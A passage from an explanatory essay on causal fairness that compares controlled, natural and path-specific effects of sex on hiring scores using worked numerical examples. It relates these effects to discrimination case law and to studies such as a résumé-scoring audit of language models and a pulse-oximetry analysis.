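The natural indirect effect is the average change when the mediators shift from one group's values to the other's and the attribute stays fixed. In the table, it is the difference between the two numbers in a row, which is 0.44 − 0.32 = 0.12 if the employer scores everyone as a woman and 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 if it scores everyone as a man.

The total effect of 0.38 is the difference between 0.32 in the top left and 0.70 in the bottom right. There are two routes between those corners:

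- Change sex, then certificates: 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38.
- Change certificates, then sex: 0.12 + 0.26 = 0.38.

Each sum combines a direct effect computed at one sex's certificate rate with an indirect effect computed from the other sex's scores. Definitions of the indirect effect differ, and Pearl's holds the attribute at its reference value. With women as the reference group, the direct effect is 0.18 and Pearl's indirect effect is 0.12, which add up to only 0.30. Nabi and Shpitser compute the indirect effect at the new value of the attribute, which gives 0.20 and a sum of 0.38. The missing 0.08 comes from an interaction between sex and the certificate. The certificate rate is 40 points higher among men, and the certificate adds 0.2 more to a man's score than to a woman's.

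Without that interaction, the controlled and natural direct effects are equal. Suppose men scored 0.35 without a certificate and 0.65 with one, and women's scores were as before. The certificate would then add 0.3 for everyone. Both controlled effects would be 0.15, as would the natural direct effect for either reference group. The indirect effect would be 0.12 under either definition, and the total effect would be 0.27.

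A developer can check for an interaction by switching the attribute at several mediator values and seeing whether the change in the score varies. The change can vary even if the model has no interaction terms. For example, in a logistic regression where being a man doubles the odds of a good rating, it raises a probability of 0.20 by 0.13 but a probability of 0.50 by 0.17.

Pearl describes a case where the indirect effect predicts the result of a policy. If the law stops employers from asking about sex and nothing else reveals it, any remaining difference between men and women comes through their qualifications. Its size depends on how much the employer then values the certificate. In the hiring example, the gap would be 0.12 if the certificate added as much for everyone as it now does for women, and 0.20 if it added as much as it now does for men. The earlier score that used sex only in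 fitting weights the certificate halfway between these, so its gap is 0.16.

A controlled effect has no indirect counterpart, because holding variables fixed can block the paths through them but can't block the direct path. Subtracting a controlled effect from the total effect doesn't give an indirect effect either. Suppose half the men and half the women held the certificate, so that sex had no influence through it. The total effect would be 0.20, and subtracting the controlled effect of 0.3 among certificate holders would give −0.10 instead of 0.

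### Matching the effect to a reform

Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive and the natural effect descriptive. In his example, a drug causes headaches, so patients who take it also take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. Someone deciding whether to recommend aspirin needs the drug's effect at fixed aspirin levels. A manufacturer that wants to remove the headaches needs the natural effect, because patients would still take different amounts of aspirin for other reasons.

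A controlled effect at one value therefore suits a policy that would set the mediator to that value. Suppose the employer puts every applicant through the certificate course before scoring them. If the scoring function stays the same, men will average 0.80 and women 0.50, so the gap will be the controlled effect of 0.3, only slightly smaller than today's 0.38. This employer should constrain the effect at m=1 and can ignore how the function scores people without a certificate, because every applicant will have one.

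The natural effect suits a reform that equalises access but leaves people free to decline the course. If women earned certificates at the men's rate, the remaining gap would be 0.26. If the college instead withdrew some advantage from men and their rate fell to the women's, the gap would be 0.18. The direct effect is larger in the first case because this predictor puts women with certificates at a particular disadvantage.

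### Scoring equally qualified people alike

Most people who accept the certificate path probably want a man and a woman with the same qualifications to get the same score. This condition is simpler than any of these averages, and it requires a controlled direct effect of zero at every mediator value.

A natural direct effect of zero is a much weaker requirement. In the hiring score that meets it in the section on discrimination law, women are ahead by 0.14 among applicants without a certificate and men are ahead by 0.21 among those with one. Averaged at the women's certificate rate, the differences cancel:

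0.6 × (−0.14) + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.

In *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020) object that average constraints allow this kind of cancellation.

A natural effect can also miss a preference that nobody in the reference group has yet encountered. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the patient takes no aspirin without it. It has a controlled direct effect if a doctor fixes the aspirin dose above zero.

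The same thing could happen in hiring. In a trade where no woman holds the certificate, a predictor could give 0.2 to everyone without one, 0.8 to men with one, and 0.5 to any woman who might earn one. With women as the reference group, the natural direct effect is zero, but the first woman to earn the certificate would score 0.3 less than a man who has it. By scoring a made-up file, an employer could find this problem before she applies.

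The average also changes when the pool changes. If the women's certificate rate rose from 40% to 80%, the natural direct effect that was zero would become 0.2 × (−0.14) + 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.14, even though the function stayed the same. If a predictor's controlled effects are all zero, its natural direct effect is zero for any pool, because any weighted average of zeros is zero.

The weaker constraint, on the natural direct effect, leaves the developer more functions to choose from, so the most accurate one that complies has an error at least as low. If the certificate predicts better ratings for men than for women, a score with no controlled effects has to ignore that difference. The natural effect also gives an auditor a single number for the size of a disparity, whereas a predictor with many mediators can have thousands of controlled effects.

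These advantages don't outweigh the drawback when people accept a mediator because it measures qualification. Someone who accepts the certificate for that reason has no grounds to accept a penalty for women who have one in exchange for a bonus for women who don't. The natural effect is still useful for measuring a problem, but the developer should remove the controlled effects.

If the controlled effect is zero for every combination of the other inputs, the attribute makes no difference to the score and the developer can leave it out at scoring time. Chikahara and colleagues agree that predicting without gender is enough when the direct path is the only unfair one. The developer still has to decide whether to use sex when fitting the model, because that choice changes the weight on the certificate.

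Chikahara and colleagues developed a method for harder cases, where some mediated paths are unfair too. For yes-or-no predictions, they try to limit the probability that the unfair paths change a person's result. They can't estimate that probability from data, so they limit an upper bound on it, which is twice the probability that the results with and without the unfair paths' effect would differ if they were statistically independent. They report only a slight loss of accuracy.

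The bound is loose, though. If an employer would shortlist half the applicants with or without the unfair influence, the bound is 1, even if the influence never changes anyone's result. If the employer would shortlist 10% either way, the bound is 0.36. It gets close to zero only when nearly everyone gets the same result. An employer that objects only to the direct path doesn't need the bound, because it can score each file twice.

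### Choosing the reference group

A developer who uses the natural direct effect has to choose which group's mediator values to keep. In the hiring example, this choice determines whether the employer reports 0.18 or 0.26. It also determines whether a predictor passes. The score in which the differences cancel at the women's certificate rate passes at that rate but fails at the men's rate, where its natural direct effect is 0.14.

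Using women as the reference group fits a woman's complaint, because she wants to know what she would have scored as a man with the qualifications she has. The calculation is also easy to explain. The employer can switch the sex on every woman's file, rescore it and average the changes.

Zhang and Bareinboim define the counterfactual direct effect, which is the natural direct effect within one group. If background variables are present, it can differ from the effect for the whole population. The version for women uses only the certificates that women actually hold, while the population version also includes men and so needs a model to predict which certificates they would have held as women.

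Other authors use the advantaged group as the baseline, as Zhang and Bareinboim usually do and Pearl did in his hiring example. This makes sense if people expect women's qualifications to catch up with men's, or think they would have done so already without unfair barriers. The share of men with certificates is then the better guide to how often a woman will face the penalty for certificate holders. Using the advantaged group may also make sense if the employer hires almost entirely from people with certificates, because differences among everyone else then have little effect on who gets hired.

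Neither group is right in every case, but the developer should choose before seeing the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to report whichever figure is smaller.

A developer could also require the natural direct effect to be zero for both reference groups. Call the controlled effects a without the certificate and b with it. The two conditions are:

0.6a + 0.4b = 0
0.2a + 0.8b = 0

The only solution is a = b = 0. With a single yes-or-no mediator, no background variables and different certificate rates, satisfying both conditions therefore means scoring equally qualified people alike. This does not hold in general. With three grades of certificate, there would be three controlled effects but still only two conditions, so the differences could cancel again.

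### What the Carson test supports

Pearl bases the natural direct effect on *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, the 1996 ruling described earlier, as do Nabi and Shpitser. They all quote the phrase "had been the same", but the wording in FindLaw's *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* is "had remained the same", which makes it a little clearer that the other facts keep the values they already had.

Their translations use opposite reference groups. With men coded as 1, Pearl starts from a man's outcome, Y(1, M(1)), and compares it with Y(0, M(1)), his outcome if the employer treated him as a woman and his qualifications stayed the same. Nabi and Shpitser start from a woman's outcome, Y(0, M(0)), and compare it with Y(1, M(0)). Averaged over the hiring pool, Pearl's comparison gives 0.26 and Nabi and Shpitser's gives 0.18.

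The formula that Pearl calls a literal translation of the court's criterion concerns one person, and he defines the population average separately. For one woman, the natural effect is also the same as the controlled effect at her own certificate status, because that status is her M(0). If she holds a certificate, her natural direct effect and the controlled effect at m=1 are both 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Di Stefano and colleagues describe their controlled-effect approach in nearly the same words as the court, with "all other factors" remaining the same. The court's criterion therefore doesn't help choose between the two definitions, but it is relevant to whether to average.

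The facts of the case suggest that the court was thinking about individuals. A white supervisor fired Cathy Carson, who was also white, and replaced her with another white person. Carson claimed she was fired because of her race. She lost because she lacked evidence, but the appeals court disagreed with the trial judge's view that a replacement of the same race ruled out her claim. It repeated the Supreme Court's remark that discrimination laws protect "persons, not classes".

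The court illustrated this with an employer that keeps Black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of its staff and white workers only if they rank in the top half. A Black worker at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white worker with the same rank would keep, and the employer can't undo this by hiring another Black worker later.

Race has no controlled direct effect on workers in the top quarter or the bottom half, but it determines the outcome for everyone in between. The natural direct effect depends on the share of the reference group in that middle band. It would be 25 percentage points if Black workers' ranks were spread evenly, but zero under the same rule if none of them ranked in the middle band this year.

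Later rulings support the individual reading. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court majority described the causal test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. It also noted that the central clause of Title VII refers to an "individual" three times.

*Bostock* also discusses *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), which resembles the hiring score example. The company allegedly refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. It argued that it favoured women overall, but the Court was not persuaded. A preference for women without young children could have made the average direct effect of sex zero or favourable to women, but the mothers the company turned away would still have had a claim.

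The same protection applies to men in the hiring example who have no certificate and score 0.12 when similar women score 0.26. According to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to win a Title VII claim. Justice Jackson wrote that the law "focuses on individuals rather than groups", as quoted by CUPA-HR, an association for higher-education HR staff.

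Researchers average anyway because they can't send the same applicant to the same human employer twice, once as a man and once as a woman, without the employer remembering the first visit. Pearl notes that tests of this kind on one person are rarely feasible, so studies of human decisions have to compare groups. Developers don't have this problem, because they can run a predictor twice on the same file. An outsider without access to the predictor may still have only group averages, which can be good evidence that something is wrong but can't show that everyone gets the same score as an equally qualified person of the other sex.

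### Building the controlled effect into a model

Di Stefano and colleagues offered an early method for removing the controlled effect during fitting. They define a fair model as one that does not learn the controlled direct effect of the attribute on the outcome. The fitting procedure minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × fairness penalty,

where the developer picks λ to set the weight on fairness. The method needs the attribute during fitting but not when the model scores new people.

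Estimating a separate controlled effect for every combination of qualifications at every step of the fitting would be slow. Di Stefano and colleagues therefore average the controlled effects of people with the same *propensity score*, which here is the probability that someone with given qualifications belongs to a particular group.

In the hiring example this loses no information. Two thirds of the applicants with a certificate are men, compared with a quarter of those without, so each certificate status has its own propensity score. With dozens of mediators, applicants with very different files can share a propensity score. Sex could then help some of these applicants and hurt others without changing the average, so the method can miss effects that its definition of fairness rules out.

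They tested the penalty with logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on synthetic data, the Adult census data and a private credit-risk dataset. They report that it reduced unfairness with a small loss in performance. The method assumes that no background variable confounds the attribute and the outcome. They defend this assumption by arguing that people usually have the attribute from birth. That is reasonable for sex but less so for race, because a child's race is correlated with the parents' wealth, which can affect the child's income in other ways.

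*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* addresses continuous attributes such as age. Sex has only one pair of values to compare, but the number of pairs of ages grows with the square of the number of ages checked. Instead of comparing pairs, the paper requires the slope of the prediction with respect to age to be zero at every value of the other inputs. If that slope is zero everywhere, the natural direct effect between any two ages is also zero. A natural direct effect of zero does not guarantee a slope of zero, again because opposite slopes can cancel in an average.

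### The gender gap in the Adult data

Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, use the natural direct effect to describe a gap in existing data. Their program, FairMind, calculates total, direct and indirect effects from a dataset and has a language model write up the results. In one example, they analyze the Adult data, US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. The outcome is whether a person earns $50,000 or less, and men are the reference group.

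They analysed the data twice with different lists of variables:

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Background variables | Education | Relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Weekly hours | Weekly hours, occupation |
| Gap between women and men | About 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Natural direct effect | About 16 points | −0.5 points |

In the first analysis, women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect accounts for about 16 of those points. If men kept their working hours but sex otherwise affected their incomes as it does women's, about 16 percentage points more of them would have low incomes. The mediators do not include occupation, so the 16 points include any effect of sex through the kind of work people do.

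In the second analysis the direct effect almost disappears. Berarducci and colleagues attribute nearly the whole gap to "relationship", which they treat as a background variable, and find no substantial discrimination. (The raw gap should not depend on which other columns an analyst uses, so the two analyses probably drew on slightly different records.)

The second result is hard to believe. The relationship column in the standard Adult data has separate categories for husbands and wives, so for many married people it records their sex. To compare men and women with the same relationship status, the formula requires the incomes of women listed as husbands, and there are hardly any. The column also fails Di Stefano and colleagues' condition that a listed variable must not measure the protected trait. A lender could fit a predictor to these data that leaves out sex, keeps "relationship", and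 has a direct effect of zero by either definition, but still scores husbands above wives.

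## When only some mediated influences are acceptable

Neither the total effect nor a direct effect is the right one to constrain if a community accepts one mediator and rejects another.

Nabi and Shpitser's example of a construction firm has this problem. They accept sex's influence on the hiring score through the strength test, but not its direct influence or its influence through the number of children. Their diagram also has an arrow from the number of children to the test results, so sex can affect the score along four paths.

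Suppose that 70% of the women who apply have children and 20% of the men do (all the figures for this firm are invented). Among applicants without children, 40% of women and 70% of men pass the test, and having children lowers either rate by 20 percentage points. The score starts at 0.3. It adds 0.1 for men and 0.4 for a pass, and subtracts 0.2 for having children. Men then average 0.624 and women 0.264, and the gap of 0.36 breaks down like this:

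| Path | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|
| Sex → score | 0.10 |
| Sex → children → score | 0.10 |
| Sex → test → score | 0.12 |
| Sex → children → test → score | 0.04 |

Setting the total effect to zero would offset the 0.12 that comes through the test alone, which the firm considers fair. Removing only the natural direct effect, with both mediators listed, would leave women 0.14 behind because of children. The natural indirect effect of 0.26 is also a poor target because it combines influences the firm accepts with ones it rejects. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) raises the same objection with a hiring example in which sex may act through education but not through hobbies.

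Deleting the number of children from the files doesn't solve the problem either, because a score based only on the test would still penalise women for having children. Women pass the test 26% of the time, but would pass 36% of the time if they had children at the men's rate.

### Writing the effect down

Nabi and Benkeser would constrain a path-specific effect here. To compute it, we switch S from 0 to 1 along the unfair paths and keep it at 0 along the others. When there are two mediators, we call the earlier one M and the later one L, so M can influence L. We write L(s, m) for the value L would take if S were s and M were m.

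Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, give an example with this structure. An analyst supplies a person's sex and age, and a language model makes up the person's education (M), employment status (L) and salary (Y). The analyst accepts sex's influence on salary through education and nothing else, so the unfair set is {S → Y, S → L → Y}. The effect is the average of

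Y(1, M(0), L(1, M(0))) − Y(0).

In the first term, M(0) is the education the person would have as a woman, and L(1, M(0)) is the employment status the same person would have as a man with that education. Y is the salary the person would have as a man with that education and employment status. The path from sex through education to employment and salary stays at S=0, because the employment status depends on the education the person would have as a woman.

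This equals the natural direct effect with education as the only listed mediator. A developer who rejects only the later mediator can therefore measure the unfair effect by leaving that mediator off the list. The construction firm rejects the earlier one, children, and accepts the later one, the test. If it also objects to the influence of children on test results, it needs

Y(1, M(1), L(0, M(1))).

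This is the score of a man who has the children he would have as a man, but the test result he would have as a woman with those children. It averages 0.504, which is 0.24 above the women's average of 0.264. That 0.24 is the sum of every row in the table except the one for the test alone. (The formula Nabi and Shpitser print for this case isolates the path through the test alone, which they call fair. This looks like a slip, and a developer should follow their description instead.)

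The total and natural direct effects are the extreme cases. If every path is unfair, every S in the expression becomes 1, which gives Y(1, M(1), L(1, M(1))) and the total effect of 0.36. If only the direct path is unfair, both mediators keep the values they take under S=0, which gives Y(1, M(0), L(0, M(0))) and the natural direct effect of 0.10.

### The recanting witness

The firm might take a different view of the path from children through the test. It could argue that the job needs strength, whatever the reason an applicant lacks it. The rule that one explaining variable makes a whole path acceptable, which Binkyte and colleagues hold, leads to the same conclusion. The firm would then reject sex → children → score but accept sex → children → test → score, and it would need

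Y(1, M(1), L(0, M(0))).

This expression uses two different values of M for the same applicant. The score uses the children the applicant would have as a man, while the test result uses the children the applicant would have as a woman. Nobody can observe both. The records show that 70% of applicants would have children as women and 20% would as men, but not how many people are in both groups. That overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 20% of applicants.

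A variable in this position is called a *recanting witness*. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) credits Avin, Shpitser and Pearl with showing in 2005 that, under the usual cross-world assumptions and with no hidden variables in the diagram, data can determine a path-specific effect if and only if it has no recanting witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) shows that, in a four-way split, an analyst can estimate the effects along the direct path and the path through only the later mediator, but generally can't separate the effects along the two paths through the earlier one.

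The firm can easily run into this problem by accident. If it lists the test as its only mediator and asks for the natural direct effect, it gets the expression above, because the unlisted children influence both the test and the score.

*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) shows that the effect can still be calculated under strong assumptions, such as linear equations with independent, normally distributed errors. In the invented firm, it can be calculated as 0.20 because the score adds the contributions of children and the test separately. If having children lowered the score only for applicants who passed the test, the effect would depend on the unknown overlap. A developer who needs this effect therefore has a reason to choose a predictor that adds the two contributions, although it will be somewhat less accurate if they interact.

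### Judging both paths together

The simpler remedy is to treat both paths through children as unfair or both as fair, since neither choice requires two values of M. If both are unfair, the effect to constrain is 0.24. If both are fair, it is the natural direct effect of 0.10.

*Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) gives the general principle that, in a model without hidden causes, data can always determine the effect if each arrow leaving the attribute carries a single value. A panel can therefore judge only the arrows that leave the attribute instead of every path. For the construction firm, the panel would answer three questions instead of four. With ten mediators, each of which can influence all later ones, it would answer 11 questions instead of 1,024.

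In their analysis of the Adult census data, Nabi and Shpitser rejected the direct effect of gender on income and every path that begins with gender's influence on marital status, but accepted the other paths through education and work. Along the rejected paths, being a man multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16. Holding that figure between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. That is a poor result, because about three quarters of the people in the data have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be more accurate.

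Nabi and Shpitser warn that if people accept one of the linked paths and reject the other, calling both unfair as a precaution only works if the effects point the same way. Suppose that having children improved test results enough for that path to favour women by 0.20. The three paths treated as unfair would add up to 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0, so the firm would pass while still penalising women by 0.20 along the two paths it objects to. Nabi and Shpitser also criticise an earlier method that deletes arrows from the diagram until the calculation works, calling this "redefining success".

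Like Binkyte and colleagues, Okanović and colleagues permit any path that contains an accepted variable. They suggest also accepting every variable that directly influences an accepted one and is influenced by the attribute, so that the data can determine the effect. In their example, education meets this condition because no other mediator comes before it. The strength test doesn't, because children influence it. The construction firm would therefore have to accept children as well, but rejecting both paths through children is closer to what the firm believes.

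### Separating qualifications from names and addresses

In *PopResume*, their audit of résumé-scoring models, Yu and colleagues use path-specific effects to split the indirect effect into a part that passes through job-relevant mediators (education and years of experience) and a part that passes through demographic proxies (first name, surname and home state). The résumés cover nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers, and the models rated each one from 0 to 100 against a job description.

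GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers show why it matters to separate the mediated influences. Being a man changed the average score by −0.03 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But men gained 1.63 points through qualifications, lost 0.78 through names and states, and lost 0.88 directly. The ordinary indirect effect would have combined the first two into a gain of 0.85, hiding the loss through names and states. These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they could still matter for applicants near a cut-off.

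Both kinds of mediator had a statistically significant effect in 53 of the audit's 120 combinations. Qualifications were the only significant route in 6 combinations, and proxies were the only one in another 6. The counts of 6 are less reliable because Yu and colleagues treat an effect as negligible whenever its 95% confidence interval includes zero, which can also happen when the estimate is imprecise. For instance, when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored images of nurses' résumés without photos, the interval for the direct effect of gender ran from −3.7 to 2.1 points.

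The proxies and the qualifications may influence each other, for example if the state people live in affects their schooling, and then it is unclear which should switch first. Yu and colleagues average two calculations of the effect through qualifications, one with the proxies at women's values and one with the proxies already switched to men's values. They do the same for the proxies, and the two averages add up to the whole indirect effect. In the certificate example, where the indirect effect was 0.12 with women's scores and 0.20 with men's, this kind of averaging would give 0.16.

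The averaging doesn't settle the direction of causation between proxies and qualifications, however. Both calculations allow proxies to influence qualifications but not the reverse, so a path from sex to state to education to score counts as a proxy path. If people instead move to another state because of their education, some of education's influence could be attributed to the proxies. An auditor who is unsure of the direction should repeat the analysis with it reversed and report both results.

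### Oxygen readings in intensive care

*Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to doctors' decisions. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen through the skin and tends to read too high for dark-skinned patients, so those who need help breathing can look healthier than they are. The researchers wanted to know how much of race's effect on the use of invasive ventilators comes through oxygen measurements rather than through the other tests and vital signs recorded after admission.

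Let S=1 for Black patients and S=0 for white patients, and let M be the other measurements and L the oxygen measurements. The effect is the average of

Y(1) − Y(1, M(1), L(0, M(1))).

The second term has the same form as the one the construction firm needs. It describes a Black patient whose oxygen measurements are what they would have been for a white patient with the same other results.

Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect in two sets of intensive-care records, one from hospitals across the US and one from a single hospital in Boston:

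| | US hospitals | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 37,222 | 4,897 |
| Effect on the share of patients ventilated | −0.21 percentage points | −0.46 percentage points |
| Effect on the length of ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

The path through oxygen measurements accounts for about two fewer ventilated patients per thousand in the first dataset and five fewer in the second. The effect on how long patients are ventilated is larger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may rely on other information when deciding whether to ventilate a patient, though they acknowledge that bias could also act through something they didn't measure. When they left out the other measurements, as an earlier study had, the estimated disparity could grow or change direction.

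The estimates depend on the assumed order of the mediators, in which the other measurements can influence the oxygen measurements but not the reverse. They also require that the two sets of measurements share no hidden cause. This second assumption is hard to satisfy in intensive care, where an unrecorded infection could affect both.

The oxygen mediators include the patient's true blood oxygen, taken from arterial samples, as well as the oximeter reading and the difference between the two. If Black and white patients differed in true oxygen levels, that difference would affect the outcome through the same path as the device's error. The extra 7.4 hours in Boston can't all be attributed to faulty readings unless the two effects are separated.

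## Whether the data can reveal the chosen effect

Nobody can observe which certificate a man would have held if he had been a woman, so estimates of these effects rest on assumptions. Estimating an effect on the real outcome requires more assumptions than estimating the same effect on a predictor's score.

### What an effect on the real outcome requires

To estimate the total effect of sex on supervisors' ratings in the invented hiring example, the employer needs data on every common cause of sex and ratings, and on any other background variable, such as age, that is related to both.

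Estimating the controlled direct effect also requires data on every common cause of the certificate and the rating. Suppose diligent people are more likely to earn a certificate and a high rating, and the training college made it harder for women to qualify. The women with certificates would then be more diligent, on average, than the men with certificates. If the employer has no record of diligence, comparing these two groups would understate the direct effect of sex.

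According to *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, the natural direct effect requires two more conditions. The first is that the attribute and the mediator have no unmeasured common cause. The second is *cross-world independence*, which means that among people with the same background variables, Y(1, m) is independent of M(0). In the example, whether someone would hold a certificate as a woman must not help predict how supervisors would rate the same person as a man with a given certificate status. *Applied mediation analyses* offers a more practical substitute, the assumption that the attribute does not influence any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. If sex affects work experience, and experience affects both certificates and ratings, that assumption fails even if the employer has recorded everyone's experience. The employer could still estimate the controlled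 direct effect in that case.

Experiments can check some of these conditions. If the college allocated places by lottery, researchers could compare the certificate's effect in the lottery with the estimate from ordinary records. They can also randomise the sex on an application form, though not the sex a person has lived as since birth. But no experiment can check cross-world independence, because researchers would have to observe the same person's rating as a man and certificate as a woman. *Mediated probabilities of causation* calls the assumption "unenforceable even in a randomized experiment".

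Assuming cross-world independence can greatly narrow the range of natural direct effects consistent with the data. Suppose all the other conditions hold in the hiring example. The records then show that 80% of applicants would get a good rating as men with a certificate, 30% would as men without one, and 40% would hold a certificate as women. With cross-world independence, the average of Y(1, M(0)) is 0.50. Subtracting the women's average of 0.32 gives a natural direct effect of 0.18. Without cross-world independence, we don't know how these groups overlap. Of the 40% who would hold a certificate as women, anywhere from half to all could be people who would get a good rating as men with one. Of the 60% who would not, anywhere from none to half could be people who would get a good rating as men without one. The average could therefore be anything from 0.20 to 0.70, and the natural direct effect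 anything from −0.12 to 0.38.

Estimating any of the three effects also requires enough people of each sex at the relevant values of the other variables. The developer can check this condition, unlike the others, by counting. The "relationship" column in the Adult data fails the check because almost no women are recorded as husbands.

### Why a predictor's own effect is easier to find

Cross-world independence matters because supervisors respond to things that are not in the file, and those things may be related to the certificate a person would have held as a woman. A predictor responds only to its inputs. Once the developer has fitted ψ, the value of ψ(1, m, x) is a known number for every certificate status m and background x. The score's natural direct effect is therefore

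Θ(ψ) = Σ [ψ(1, m, x) − ψ(0, m, x)] × P(M(0) = m | X = x) × P(X = x),

where the sum runs over all values of m and x. The only unknown is how M(0) is distributed among people with the same background. If the attribute and the mediator have no unmeasured common cause, this is the distribution of M among people with S=0 and that background. Hidden causes of the rating don't matter, and neither does cross-world independence.

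| Effect | Assumptions for the real outcome | Assumptions for a known predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Total | No unmeasured common cause of S and Y | No unmeasured common cause of S and M |
| Controlled direct | The same, and none of M and Y | None |
| Natural direct | The same, and none of S and M, and cross-world independence | No unmeasured common cause of S and M |

The total effect is the easiest to estimate for the real outcome. For a predictor, the easiest is the controlled direct effect, which the developer can find without causal assumptions by scoring each file twice, once with sex recorded as female and once as male. The natural direct effect among women alone also needs no causal assumption, because it uses the certificates they actually hold.

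Even when men and women differ in unmeasured ways that affect certificates, the score's natural direct effect for the whole pool stays within a fairly narrow range. Half the applicants are women, and 40% of them hold a certificate. The share of men who would hold one if they were women could be anything from 0% to 100%, so if every applicant were a woman, between 20% and 70% of the pool would hold one. Since the direct effect is 0.1 without a certificate and 0.3 with one, the natural direct effect lies between 0.14 and 0.24.

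The shortcut works only if the mediator list includes every input that the attribute influences. It also doesn't help with a recanting witness, because we can't learn from the scoring function what mediator values the same person would have as a man and as a woman.

### When the effect on the outcome still matters

An employer that wants to know whether its supervisors treat women unfairly needs the effect on the ratings themselves. A developer also needs this effect to make the score reproduce the outcome's indirect effect, or to use Nabi and Shpitser's "fair world" method, which changes the model of the outcome.

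Outsiders face the same difficulty when a predictor's formula is secret. COMPAS, the commercial score for defendants, does not use race as an input. Nabi and Shpitser didn't have its formula, so they modelled a two-level version of the score from public records. They estimated that, along the direct path, being African-American instead of white multiplied the odds of being predicted to reoffend by 2.1. If the formula ignores race, this figure must come from inputs missing from the public records or from errors in the model. For an outsider, the score is an outcome with hidden causes, so all the assumptions in the middle column apply again.

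### Three ways to estimate a natural direct effect

A *plug-in* estimator puts fitted models into the formula above. For the score, it uses ψ itself, and for the real outcome, it replaces ψ with a model of the average outcome. In the hiring example, this gives 0.18 again.

A *weighting* estimator uses actual ratings and needs no outcome model. It weights the men to match the women's certificate rate. Only 20% of men lack a certificate, compared with 60% of women, so each man without one counts three times and each man with one counts half. The men's weighted average is 0.2 × 3 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50, and subtracting the women's 0.32 again gives 0.18. When there are background variables, the weights also make each sex resemble the whole pool. Nabi and Benkeser describe an alternative that weights predictions instead of ratings. For the natural direct effect, it scores each woman's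 file twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's, then weights the women so that their backgrounds match the pool's.

A *combined* estimator corrects the plug-in result using weighted gaps between predicted and actual outcomes. It needs models of the attribute, the mediator and the outcome, but it approaches the true effect in large samples if any two are correct.

This protection seems valuable. Nabi and Shpitser recommended the weighting or combined estimator for developers who choose an outcome model for its predictive accuracy, because such a model may be wrong and its errors could then affect the estimate of discrimination.

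### What happens when the outcome model is wrong

Nabi and Benkeser's simulations suggest the opposite for a constraint on the predictor. They generated 1,000 datasets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,600 people. They treated the direct path and a path through a later mediator as unfair, and the combined effect of these paths on the outcome was about 0.96. They then used each estimator in turn to fit predictors that were meant to have no effect through these paths.

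When every model was correct, all four estimators led to predictors that met the constraint in large samples. Nabi and Benkeser then misspecified the outcome model by leaving out an interaction between two background variables. Unsurprisingly, none of the resulting predictors was as accurate as possible. The plug-in and the alternative weighting estimator still brought the unfair effect close to zero in large samples, but the ordinary weighting estimator did not. The results for the combined estimator were less clear, but the effect seemed to be settling above zero.

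The ordinary weighting and combined estimators fail here because they estimate the effect on the real outcome, while the constraint applies to the effect on the fitted predictor's output. The two effects differ if the outcome model is wrong. Suppose the employer fits a linear model in which the certificate adds the same amount for both sexes. Sex then has a direct effect of about 0.23 on the score, although its natural direct effect on ratings is 0.18. If the employer estimates 0.18 from the ratings and removes that much from the score, an effect of about 0.05 remains.

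In a second simulation, with 100 background variables, the plug-in and alternative weighting estimators beat the combined estimator on accuracy and fairness, although Nabi and Benkeser had expected the combined estimator to do best in small samples. A developer constraining a predictor should use one of those two, and keep the combined estimator for studying real outcomes. The models of the attribute and the mediators still have to be right, because the correction to the predictor depends on them.

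### Who gets into the data

The attribute can also influence who appears in the records. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, give the example of law school applicants. If the men who applied had been born female, some might never have gone to college or taken the entrance exam. The usual causal models nevertheless imply that, as a group, these men would have looked just like the women who applied. Fawkes and colleagues also imagine an applicant whose disability halves the time available for study. Anyone who applies despite this is probably exceptional, yet the usual method would treat the same person without the disability as an average applicant.

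They devised a test that can rule out the usual models, and the Adult data fail it. The dataset includes everyone in the underlying census records who meets certain conditions, such as working some hours and earning more than $100 a year. Women are 0.475 times as likely as men to be in it. For the usual models to hold, a woman who is certain to be included would need a probability of 1 ÷ 0.475, or about 2.1, of being included if she were a man, but a probability can't exceed 1.

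Fawkes and colleagues conclude that Nabi and Shpitser's analysis of the Adult data does not meet the conditions that guarantee its effects can be estimated. This does not show that the estimates are wrong, or in which direction any error would run. Fawkes and colleagues discuss Berkeley only to illustrate what a path-specific analysis has to estimate, and they don't run their test on it. They leave race out of the formal argument because, unlike sex at birth, race is related to family wealth and neighbourhood from the start, so the usual assumption is implausible even for a whole population.

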